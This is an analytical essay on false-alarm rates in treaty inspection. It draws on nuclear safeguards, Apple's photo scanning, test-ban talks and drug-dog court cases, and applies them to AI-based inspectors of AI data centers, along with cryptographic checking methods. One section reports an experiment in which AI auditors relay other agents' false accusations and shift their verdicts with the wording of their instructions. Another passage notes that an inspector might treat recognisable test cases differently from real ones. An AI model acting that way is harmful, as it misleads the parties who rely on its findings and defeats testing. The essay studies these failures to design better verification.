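States, unlike earthquakes, respond to being monitored. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a statistical test in which one player can manipulate the data to hide illegal acts. The inspected party then decides how often breaches occur, whereas Bayes' rule takes that frequency as given. The inspector's main aim also changes. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) says it is to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as surely and as early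 as possible.

A simple version of such a game shows how false alarms affect deterrence. Over one period, say a year, a state gains *G* from an undetected breach and loses *L* if it is caught. A false accusation costs a compliant state *F* and happens with probability *α*. The inspector catches a breach with probability *D*. Complying is worth −*αF* on average, and cheating is worth (1 − *D*)*G* − *DL*. The state therefore complies if

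*D* ≥ (*G* + *αF*) / (*G* + *L*)

If punishment hurts a state twice as much as a breach benefits it, and false accusations never happen, the inspector has to catch one breach in three. If an honest state is falsely accused in half of all periods, and a false accusation hurts as much as a true one, the inspector has to catch two in three.

The probabilities in this condition cover the whole period, not a single item. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that if timing does not matter to the players in a series of inspections, it is enough to consider the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation. An inspector that raises 100 false alarms a day is certain to accuse an honest state within the year. If the inspecting party punished every unconfirmed alarm, *α* would be 1, the formula would require perfect detection, and an honest state would be no better off than a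 cheating one.

If the inspector deters all cheating, every alarm it raises is false. The inspecting party will then be tempted to stop investigating alarms, and once it stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. To avoid this, the inspecting party can commit in advance to following up a fixed share of alarms, even though it expects nearly all of them to be false. The inspected party has to agree to that commitment too, because it will bear much of the burden of the follow-ups.

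### The error rates that nuclear inspectors accept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called nuclear safeguards, and the IAEA sets their error probabilities before it sees the data. In one test, it compares the amount of material in a plant's records with the amount physically there. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, a gap is normal because every measurement is slightly off, so the IAEA tests whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain.

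The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of such tests low, for example at 1 percent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. When it checks items such as cylinders of uranium, it plans samples to give a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. The actual probability can be lower, because an inspector may pick a tampered item and fail to recognize it. The three percentages are planning goals. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group proposed the first numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

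A test that rarely raises false alarms can also miss real diversions, as at a reprocessing plant that Cochran describes. The plant handles 80 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent when such a plant accounts for its plutonium. That is 8 kilograms, which is also the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. If the false-alarm probability is set at 1 percent, the test raises an alarm only when at least about 19 kilograms seem to be missing. It would detect a diversion of 8 kilograms only about 9 percent of the time. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and other measures.

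A false-alarm rate of 1 percent works for nuclear material because inspectors run far fewer tests than the AI inspector, which would raise 10,000 false alarms a day at that rate. A plant that balances its nuclear material accounts once a year would average one false alarm a century. Nuclear inspectors can also return and measure again, and the IAEA investigates a suspicious gap before it accuses anybody. The rules that protect an AI company's secrets make it much harder for an inspector to go back and check.

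### Apple's plan to search photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, without letting Apple see anything else. Apple published a detailed review of the system's safeguards (Apple, 2021).

The phone would compute a code for each photo with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it is designed to give the same code after someone resizes or crops the picture. The phone would compare the code with an encrypted list derived from the databases of child-protection organizations, without revealing the result for a single photo to either the phone or Apple. Until an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers could not read any of them. The servers also could not count the matches, because the phone would mix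 in dummy results.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open only reduced copies of the matching photos. A second perceptual hash would check them, and then a human reviewer would look at them. Apple would disable the account and report the user only if the reviewer confirmed the match. A user who thought this was a mistake could appeal.

Apple aimed for a chance of less than one in a trillion that the threshold would wrongly flag a given account. In its test, 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches. Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million, about 30 times worse, and a library larger than any that existed. At that rate, a library of five million photos would have five false matches on average. If false matches are independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about three in 100 trillion, which is below Apple's target.

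But photos in one library are not independent. People take dozens of nearly identical pictures of the same scene, and NeuralHash is supposed to give near-copies the same code, so if one falsely matches, the others probably will too. If an account holds 30 near-copies of one harmless picture and the system counts each copy, the chance of crossing the threshold under Apple's own assumption is about one in a million, a million times the stated limit. Apple's test measured how often single photos match, so it could not show how matches cluster in one account. An AI inspector would face the same problem if one harmless but odd-looking job ran thousands of times a day.

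The second hash has a similar weakness. It protects against pictures altered to fool NeuralHash, because the same alteration is unlikely to fool a different algorithm. But both hashes compare photos with the same collection of known images, so if that collection included a harmless picture, both would match it. Because Apple could not inspect the originals, it planned to use only entries that organizations in at least two countries had submitted separately.

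Apple's last safeguard against these shared errors was a human reviewer, who would see that the pictures were harmless. Rivals that choose a verdict-only inspector have ruled out that step. They would also find it harder to copy Apple's high threshold. Apple was looking for collections, so it could ignore an account with a handful of matches, but a treaty may forbid even a single training run. Waiting for 30 alarms makes sense only if a violation leaves many separate traces.

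Most of the public criticism concerned issues other than error rates. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among those concerned about the plan, and critics feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* reports that the think tank's technology institute joined more than 90 other organizations in urging Apple to abandon the plan. Some Apple employees also objected, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*.

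Apple replied that it would refuse any request to add other kinds of images and that outside auditors could check the list. Critics had only Apple's word that it would keep refusing, and a lower false-alarm rate would not have reassured them. Apple later withdrew the plan, so nobody tested the one-in-a-trillion figure in use.

### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide how many ambiguous signals they would follow up. Seismometers pick up both underground explosions and earthquakes. Shea writes in *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff* that American sensors detected hundreds of seismic events in the Soviet Union every year, about a dozen of them nuclear tests. When the readings did not show whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, inspectors would have to visit the site, and Moscow regarded such visits as an opportunity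 for spying.

Soviet and American experts disagreed about how many seismic signals would be ambiguous (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). In 1958 they jointly recommended a worldwide monitoring network. The Soviets estimated that it would fail to identify 20 events a year as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and the Americans estimated 100. A year later Carl Romney, an American seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone would have 100 to 500 such events a year. By the early 1970s the real figure had proved to be about zero. Romney had very little data, since only two of the underground explosions in the latest American test series had produced usable signals. Estimates of an AI inspector's false-alarm rate could be as far off if they rest on a few trials.

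The United States asked for fewer inspections as the science improved. In 1960 it wanted the right to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union. By 1962 new data suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year above the proposed size limit would remain unidentified there, and the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections. In February 1963 it lowered the demand to seven, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

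Soviet negotiators asked how the Americans arrived at their inspection quota. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that it depended on the number of unidentified events. He doubted that there was an exact formula and added that political judgments came into play. He also pointed out a practical problem with three inspections, which was that the United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year and have only two for everything before that.

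The right number of inspections depends on how much Moscow valued a secret test and feared exposure, and seismologists could not measure either. As a rough calculation, suppose 12 earthquakes a year look suspicious and the Soviet Union hides one nuclear test among them. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test when they visit one, three inspections find it 23 percent of the time and seven find it 54 percent. By the condition for compliance above, and ignoring false accusations, seven inspections deter a state that would lose twice as much from being caught as it would gain from a secret test, but three do not. If the state would lose four times as much, three are enough. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

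Some officials looked for a way around the deadlock. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner told President Kennedy that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions that held little of military interest. Washington could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the country, plus two in the Kuriles alone. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. The parties could also pool the quota over five years, so that an inspecting party could make more visits in a year when it had many suspicions. An AI agreement could similarly allow more follow-ups where the records are least sensitive.

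The talks never closed the gap. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

An AI agreement would face the same choice with worse numbers. If the inspected party in the worked example committed one breach a year instead of one a day, screening followed by a fully independent recheck would produce about 37 alarms a year, at most one of them true. If the parties had agreed on seven follow-ups a year, they would have about a 15 percent chance of catching the breach. If half of the screening's false alarms recurred in the recheck, there would be about 18,000 alarms a year, and seven follow-ups would almost certainly miss the breach.

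## How an inspector's false-alarm rate can be known

If the parties to a verdict-only inspection never open the records behind any alarm, even years of daily use will not show them how many alarms were false. The inspecting party would then have no track record to cite in a dispute.

An inspector's record in ordinary use sets an upper limit on its false-alarm rate. If it flags 100 items out of a million, at most 100 alarms are false, so it wrongly flags at most about one compliant item in 10,000. But the limit is the same whether those alarms were all mistakes or all correct. The same doubt remains when alarms are rarer. Suppose an inspector reports "compliant" for 300 million items and then raises a single alarm. The inspecting party can point out that the inspector almost never accuses anyone, but the accused can reply that one mistake in 300 million items would produce the same record.

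Police forces have faced a version of this problem for decades with drug-detection dogs, which also give a verdict without reasons.

### What American courts decided about drug dogs

In *United States v. Place* (1983), drug agents had a dog sniff a traveler's suitcases at a New York airport. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a sniff discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics, and that it knew of no other investigative procedure that revealed so little. It concluded that sniffing luggage in a public place was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The argument for a verdict-only inspector rests on the same reasoning, which assumes that the verdict is usually right.

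In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), Roy Caballes disputed the assumption that drug-detection dogs alert only to contraband. A dog had alerted at the trunk of his car during a speeding stop, and troopers had found marijuana inside. The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that the record contained no evidence about error rates and that Caballes had not claimed that a mistaken alert, by itself, revealed anything private.

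Justice David Souter wrote in dissent, "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction." His opinion, available on FindLaw, mentions a dog that a court had accepted as reliable although it gave false positives between 7 and 38 percent of the time. A study that Illinois had cited put the figure for dogs in artificial tests at 12.5 to 60 percent, depending on how long they searched. Souter's main point was that police open the trunk after an alert, so a false alert exposes whatever private things an innocent driver keeps there. An AI inspector's false alarm would put an innocent state under similar pressure to open its records, and the secrecy that made inspection acceptable would be lost.

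*Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned how to prove that a drug-sniffing dog is reliable. A dog named Aldo had alerted twice at the door of Clayton Harris's truck, and police searched it each time. Neither search found any drug that Aldo could recognize, although the first turned up ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court required the police to produce records of the dog's work in the field, including alerts that had led to nothing. Aldo's handler had logged only the alerts that ended in an arrest.

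The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan argued that field records can hide a dog's misses and overstate its false alarms. When a dog misses drugs, nobody searches the car, so nobody notices the mistake. When a search finds nothing, the dog may have correctly smelled drugs that were there earlier. The designers of a controlled test know where the drugs are, so good results can be enough to justify trusting an alert. However, the defendant must have a chance to challenge the tests, the dog's record or the circumstances of the particular alert.

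Kagan's argument is even stronger for an AI inspector if nobody searches after its alarms, because its field record then cannot show which alarms were false. But she also relied on the incentives of the police, who waste time and run risks if their dogs are inaccurate. A government that benefits from accusing its rival has less reason to want an accurate inspector. Harris's lawyers asked whether Aldo's training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are and so cannot cue the dog. They raised this too late for the Court to consider it.

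### Roadside results and handlers' expectations

The Chicago Tribune's *Drug-sniffing Dogs In Traffic Stops Often Wrong* (2011) shows how little field records can establish about an inspector's false-alarm rate. The newspaper analyzed data from 2007 to 2009 that Illinois had collected to study racial profiling. Officers found drugs or drug paraphernalia after only 44 percent of alerts, and after 27 percent of alerts involving Hispanic drivers.

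The data had large gaps. The Chicago police and the state police reported no searches based on alerts, and only six of the suburban departments averaged ten or more alerts a year. The state had not told departments what counted as an alert. Handlers blamed lingering scent for many of the fruitless searches. A trainer who worked with about 60 local police dogs agreed that this happens but said it could not explain all the errors.

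Even complete data of this kind would not give a false-alarm rate. The 44 percent is the share of alerts that were true. Calculating the false-alarm rate also requires the number of clean cars that the dogs sniffed. With 56 false alerts out of 100, the rate would be 5.6 percent if the dogs had sniffed 1,000 clean cars and 28 percent if they had sniffed only 200.

The figure for Hispanic drivers is just as ambiguous. Handlers may have cued more false alerts at their cars, or officers may have brought dogs to those cars on weaker suspicion, so that fewer of them contained drugs. Similarly, if inspections confirmed a smaller share of the alarms against one of two rival states, that state would call the inspector biased, but the same pattern would appear if it broke the rules less often.

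Lisa Lit, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, and a former dog handler, worked with two colleagues to test the effect of handlers' expectations in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011). They took 18 certified teams, each a dog and its handler, to a church that was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives (UC Davis, 2011). They told the handlers that each of four rooms might hold up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark a scent's location in two of the rooms.

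None of the rooms contained a target scent. One room had only the red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to tempt the dogs, one had both in the same place, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches, and the handlers reported 225 alerts. Only 21 searches ended without an alert (Erowid, 2011, *False Alerts*). The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but their locations did. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and the paper had more influence than the sausage.

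These numbers do not give a false-alarm rate for working dogs, because the researchers had misled the handlers. They also recorded the handlers' reports rather than the dogs' behavior. A dog may have reacted to its handler's posture, or the handler may have seen an alert that never happened.

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) reports a more realistic follow-up in which nobody lied to the handlers. Twenty professional teams searched three areas, and 40 percent of them gave a false alert in the last, which was empty. Half of the handlers knew in advance that one area was empty, but this made no difference to the number of false alerts. In a second experiment, teams did about equally well whether or not the observer could watch the search and give hints. Blind testing thus guards against a problem that appears only under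 some conditions.

### An AI auditor that repeated other agents' accusations

AI auditors can also base their verdicts on other people's expectations. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six steps, such as manufacture, inspection and freight, and had an AI agent handle each step and file a report. In half of the runs, Arslan planted one defect, either a figure that contradicted the records or a missing document, and left the other half clean. A different AI model, the auditor, then read the six reports and the initial paperwork. Arslan told it that there might or might not be a defect and that reporting none was a correct answer.

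All six agents were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in some runs and of GPT-4.1 Mini in others. The table shows how often the auditor named a party as the source of a defect.

| Type of run | Claude agents | GPT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, and no agent raised an alarm | 0% | 0% |
| Clean, but an agent raised a false alarm | 62.6% of 281 runs | 34.4% of 2,868 runs |
| Defective | 40.4% of 3,999 runs | 40.5% of 4,000 runs |

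With Claude agents, the auditor accused somebody more often after a false alarm in a clean run than in runs that had a defect. This comparison makes the auditor look worse than it is, because the auditor had an alarm to repeat in every false-alarm run, while many defective runs probably had none. In a screening test, Claude Haiku flagged only 12.5 percent of the steps in defective runs. With six steps in a run, at least a quarter of those runs must have had no alarm.

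Arslan concludes that the auditor relays accusations more than it checks them. The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 clean runs where the agents stayed silent. False alarms by the agents were fairly rare, so the auditor's overall rate of false accusations was lower than the table suggests. By a rough calculation from Arslan's counts, it accused an innocent party in about 0.6 percent of all clean runs with Claude agents and 3.4 percent with GPT agents. Those rates are roughly 60 and 340 times the one in 10,000 assumed in the earlier worked example.

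The wording of the instructions mattered even more. In an earlier trial, Arslan mistakenly used instructions which stated that somebody had introduced a defect. The auditor then agreed that there was a defect in 62.3 percent of the silent clean runs with one set of agents and 83.3 percent with the other. Arslan reads these figures as a measure of obedience to the instructions, not of how often the auditor invents a defect. Such obedience would still be a serious fault in an inspector, because one sentence raised the rate of false findings from zero to these levels, much like Lit's red paper. The sentence also made the auditor worse at finding real defects in runs with GPT agents, where it named the right source 26.0 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent under the neutral wording. Its accuracy with Claude agents did not change.

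Arslan traced part of the problem to a phrase in the agents' reports that named the step the agent suspected. In runs with GPT agents where no agent had suspected the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1 percent of the time. When Arslan deleted the phrase and changed nothing else, the auditor found the right step 45.2 percent of the time. When the auditor read the raw paperwork instead of the reports, it succeeded 60.3 percent of the time. When an agent had suspected the right step, however, deleting the phrase lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the phrase when the agents' suspicions were wrong.

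If a second inspector checking an alarm learns that the first one flagged the item, or receives only flagged items, it has a reason to expect a breach. The parties could avoid this by hiding the first verdict and mixing the flagged items with a larger number of ordinary ones.

The experiment differs from a treaty inspection in several ways. Arslan simulated the supply chain, used only two models as agents, and designed the study to test a different hypothesis, which failed. The analysis of clean runs was exploratory. The auditor mostly read other agents' reports, whereas a verdict-only inspector would read the records directly and have fewer accusations to copy.

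Arslan reports two other measurements that also show high error rates. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, at least one of the six agents raised a false alarm in 21.3 percent of clean runs with GPT agents and 14.1 percent with Claude agents. If the agents' errors were independent, the rate for a single agent would be about 4 percent for GPT and 2.5 percent for Claude. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems the logs of real failures in groups of AI agents and asked which agent was to blame. The best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time.

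The rate of false accusations by AI auditors in these tests ranges from zero to more than 80 percent, depending on the model, the instructions and the material. A rate measured with one set of instructions does not carry over to another. Dog handlers make a similar point in *Insights from the field* (2026), where one recalls that his dog would work for another handler, but not at full effort. The parties would therefore have to test the complete inspector, including its model, instructions, rules and software, in the form they will use.

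### How many clean cases a test needs

Suppose that the parties run an inspector on *n* cases that they know to be compliant and it raises no alarm. If its true false-alarm rate is *a*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The parties can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *a* once that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *a*) ≈ 3/*a*

For a rate of one in 10,000, *n* is 29,956 clean cases without a false alarm. If the inspector raises some false alarms, the test has to be larger to support the same rate.

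| False alarms in the test | Clean cases needed | Chance that an inspector with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 or fewer | 47,000 | 31% |
| 2 or fewer | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 or fewer | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 or fewer | 170,000 | 77% |

The smallest test is a poor choice because an inspector twice as good as the standard would still fail it about four times out of five, as the last column shows. Before the test starts, the parties also have to fix its size and the number of errors they will allow. Otherwise, either side could stop the test at a moment that suits it.

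In one test, Arslan's auditor made no accusations in 7,996 clean runs. The runs were not independent, because they came from at most 480 basic cases, which Arslan repeated with different wording and settings. Independent runs would have supported a false-alarm rate below about one in 2,700. If repetitions of a case tend to produce the same answer, the test supports only a rate below about one in 160. An inspector's test needs 30,000 cases that differ in whatever might confuse the inspector. Tests of dogs are much smaller. The 40 percent in DeChant and colleagues' blank area was 8 teams out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 64 percent.

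Measuring how often an inspector misses breaches takes far fewer cases than measuring its false-alarm rate. If it catches all 29 planted breaches in a test, the parties can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of breaches like those.

An inspector that reads a million cases a day would get through 30,000 in about 45 minutes, but it is hard to know that the cases are clean. If one in 1,000 contains a real but unnoticed breach, the test includes about 30 breaches, and a good inspector would fail for flagging them. The parties therefore need labels that are more accurate than the inspector. If an expert took ten minutes to check each case, 30,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

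Some cases have no clear label. Arslan had a person check a sample of the simulated cases. In about half of those with a missing document, the checker thought it was debatable whether the gap mattered, even though Arslan had written the cases and knew exactly what was missing. Rules about AI research would produce many more such disputes.

### Where the test cases come from

Neither side can use the other's secret files to test the inspector. The parties could instead use public code, invented cases, or some of each side's own records. Public and invented cases are easy to share, but they may not resemble what the inspector will read. Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, found that explosives dogs at first did poorly at detecting C4 and TNT in taped boxes, although security forces routinely use such dogs to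 search packages. Similarly, a false-alarm rate measured on public code could be misleading for a secret data center that runs unusual but legal jobs. Each side's own records would be more realistic, but the other side would have to trust that they were clean.

Blind tests by both sides would reduce this distrust. Suppose each side prepares 15,000 cases it considers compliant and a few dozen it considers breaches, writes down the correct answers, and gives the other side a cryptographic commitment to the list. The operators mix the cases with ordinary records so that neither the inspector nor the people running it know which are tests. Afterward, both sides reveal their answers and check them against the commitments.

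Each side could still choose cases that favor it. The inspecting party could submit clean cases that are easy to recognize, to make the inspector look accurate, and the inspected party could submit borderline cases and call them compliant, to make the inspector look careless. Reporting the results for the two sets separately would expose the difference. Any case on which the sides disagree would also show that they read the rule differently, which is better to learn before an accusation.

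Planted breaches carry a greater risk. If the inspected party plants them and learns which ones the inspector missed, it can use the test to find a disguise that works. If the inspecting party plants them, the inspected party may learn what kinds of violation its rival has in mind. Even if the parties release only totals, a party that submits 50 versions of one disguise could work out from the total whether the disguise succeeded. An AI inspector might also recognize an artificial case as a test and treat it differently from a real one.

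A neutral body could prepare the test cases and keep the answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for the firms that would examine AI companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and it would get its authority from a government that approves its standards. Rival states have no common government, so they would have to set up such a body jointly and agree on its staff. The staff would then know what each side counts as a violation.

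Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, an inspector would need a new test whenever it gets a new model or new instructions, or the data center starts a new kind of work. The inspected party would have a good argument against any alarm from an untested version, including an alarm that newer software raises about old records.

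### Opening a sample of alarms and publishing the results

Tests measure errors on prepared cases. To learn what happens in real use, the parties could agree to open a random sample of alarms. Even a small sample can be informative. If half of all alarms were true, the chance of opening ten and finding no breach would be about one in 1,000. If the parties opened 30 and found no breach, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one alarm in ten was true.

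But every opening exposes some of the inspected party's secrets, and if most alarms are false, most openings would expose an innocent party. If the inspected party can refuse an opening, it will refuse more often when it is guilty, so the alarms it allows to be opened will make the inspector look less reliable than it is. The method also fails when alarms are rare. With one alarm a year, opening a random tenth would mean one opening a decade.

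Publishing how often the inspecting party withdraws an alarm reveals less secret information, but the figure depends on the party's willingness to admit mistakes. Lammers, a defense lawyer, describes an extreme case in *Canine Sniffs*. When asked how often his dog gave false positives, a police handler testified, "He doesn't give any false positives." He said there were only alerts that the police had been unable to verify at the time. An inspecting party that took the same view would never withdraw an alarm, so its published error rate would be zero.

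The published record would therefore have to include unresolved alarms. Suppose an inspector raises 40 alarms, of which checks confirm 4, the inspecting party withdraws 6, and 30 stay in dispute. The share of alarms that are false then lies between 15 and 90 percent. Reporting only the ten resolved alarms would give 60 percent, which would look far more precise than the evidence allows.

Publishing the figures also does not guarantee that anybody acts on them. A law in the Australian state of New South Wales required the state ombudsman to monitor drug dogs for two years. The ombudsman concluded that the dogs had overwhelmingly led to public searches that found no drugs, or to the detection of minor offenses. Erowid gives the success rate in that review as 26 percent. AAP's *renewed call to end festival drug dogs strip searches* reports police figures for about ten years from 2013. Of more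 than 94,000 searches after a dog's alert, nearly 71,000 found nothing, a success rate of 25 percent.

The two sides in New South Wales disagreed on what counted as an error. According to Erowid, 60 percent of the people on whom police found no drugs admitted earlier contact with cannabis, in some cases more than a year before. The review suggested that the dogs might have smelled residue from that contact, which Erowid dismissed as an excuse. An AI inspector could cause the same argument if it flagged leftover code from a project that the inspected party had legally ended before the agreement began. One side would call this a false alarm, and the other would call it a correct detection.

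## Checking an alarm without opening the secret data

Two sides that disagree about whether an alarm over leftover code is false may agree on every fact and differ only on what the rule covers. Other accused states will dispute the facts. They may say that the file is a forgery, or that the inspector misread a weather simulation. An arbiter who separates these objections can settle some of them by calculation, without seeing the records.

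| Question | Methods that help to answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Was this the real data? | Cryptographic commitments | Whether the data was true and complete in the first place |
| Did the computer do what the accused claims? | Refereed delegation, exact replay, statistical checks, zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the agreement allowed the computation |
| Does the content break the rule? | Second opinions from other models, debate between AI advocates, human judgment | Some doubt always remains |

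Baker and colleagues similarly separate checking that models and outputs "were generated as claimed" from checking that the models, data and code have the required properties. An arbiter needs the first check before the second, because an opinion about a file's content is useless if the accused has swapped the file.

### Was this the real data?

The accused cannot swap a flagged file for a harmless one, because both sides already hold the original's SHA-256 hash. The replacement would need to have the same hash, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. A machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need more than 10⁵⁰ years to try that many.

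The commitment also limits what the inspector can claim. If the verdict names the flagged hash, the inspector cannot later say the alarm was about a different file. If the inspector invents a damaging passage, the accused can refute it by showing the true file to an arbiter, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one.

A hash can reveal a short or predictable record. If a log entry can only be "training" or "ordinary use", the inspecting party can hash both phrases and see which result matches. The inspected party can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping the number secret until somebody needs to check the entry.

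The parties may also want to check one passage without opening the whole file. They can do this with a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. The inspected party hashes every passage separately, keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and hands over only that hash. To prove that a passage belongs to a record of a million passages, it reveals the passage and the 20 neighboring hashes along the path to the top, which take up 640 bytes. The arbiter recomputes the path and checks that it ends in the hash handed over, without seeing the other passages.

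### Finding the step where two computers part ways

If the data is genuine, the next dispute may be about what the computer did with it. Suppose two computers start from the same data, run the same program and end with different results. A referee could repeat the whole computation, but would then need a machine as large as theirs. The cryptographers Canetti, Riva and Rothblum found a method, called refereed delegation, in which the referee repeats only one step.

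Suppose two parties disagree about the result of a computation with a trillion steps. Each party can hash the computer's state, meaning the contents of its memory, after any step. The referee asks both parties for the hash of the state after step 500 billion. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half of the computation, and if they differ, it began in the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of the disputed half, and so on. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 40 rounds leave a single step, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The parties agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so the referee carries out the step and sees who is wrong. Over the 40 rounds, the two parties together send 80 hashes, or 2,560 bytes.

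Lying about the intermediate hashes does not help a dishonest party. It accepted the same starting point as the honest party but claims a different end, so at least one of its hashes does not follow from the one before. The search finds such a hash however the dishonest party answers. The guarantee fails if both parties are wrong, because the referee may accept a false result. Rival states are unlikely to collude, but they could both run the same faulty software.

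*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to machine learning. Each training step adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, and hashing them all takes time. For a model with eight billion parameters, one hash of the training state took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. The parties therefore save the state only at intervals, as checkpoints. The referee compares up to 100 hashes from each side at once to find the interval in which they first differ, and the parties rerun that interval with finer checkpoints. This reduces the trillion-step dispute from 40 rounds to six. With 100 checkpoints at each level, each party reruns about 1 percent of the training but has to store a few terabytes, while with 20 it reruns just under 6 percent and stores a few hundred gigabytes.

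Once the referee has found the training step, Verde repeats the search inside it to find the first operation on which the parties differ, such as one multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Sometimes the referee can resolve the dispute from the hashes alone, for instance if one party used the wrong input. Otherwise the referee repeats that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

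Verde does little for secrecy because it is meant for customers who rent computers from companies they do not trust. Its referee knows the model's structure, starting weights and training data, which a rival state wants to hide. The parties could run the whole procedure inside the sealed evaluation environment. They could also continue the search below the level of a whole operation, as Arun and colleagues allow, until a single multiplication remains and the referee sees only a few numbers.

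Refereed delegation would also remove the accused state's veto in Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, where a state can block every alarm by programming its own computer never to return "breach". The inspector's verdict is the result of a computation, so if both sides' computers are supposed to run the same inspector on the same record, the rigged one has to depart from the agreed program at some step, and the search would find that step. The search would also find an accidental fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping one bit in the chip's memory. That error would vanish when the same machine repeated the step, whereas a rigged program would normally produce the same error again.

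### Rounding differences that look like cheating

Comparing hashes works only if honest computers get exactly the same result, and AI chips often do not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. A calculator that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

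An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them slightly affects the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so when two tokens score almost the same, a tiny discrepancy can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a test that gave one model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

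A difference in the last digit changes the whole hash, so an honest state can look like it is cheating, and a cheating state can blame a mismatch on such a difference. Engineers have dealt with this by making the results identical or by measuring how much honest results vary.

Arun and colleagues make results identical by fixing the order of additions on every chip. This made a model with one billion parameters take 58 percent longer in ordinary use and 67 percent longer in training on one type of chip. A model with eight billion parameters took 98 percent longer in ordinary use and 126 percent longer in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on extra data. Their software also works only when the whole model runs on a single chip, and the largest models run on many.

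*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* avoids the slowdown by recording the settings that determine the order. Cankaya, its author, also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In one comparison it matched the real chip on all 71 million intermediate numbers. An inspecting party could therefore check a rival's computations without owning or trusting the rival's chips. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical exchanges a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, would take three server processors for the arithmetic alone and at least ten times as many if the rounding is imitated too.

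With such a record, rounding can serve as evidence, because a state that ran different software from what it declared would leave a different pattern in the last digits. However, some chip routines add partial results in whatever order they finish, which makes the outcome truly random. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for compressed models. The imitation program also does not yet cover training or the design of most leading models, in which only some parts of the model process each token.

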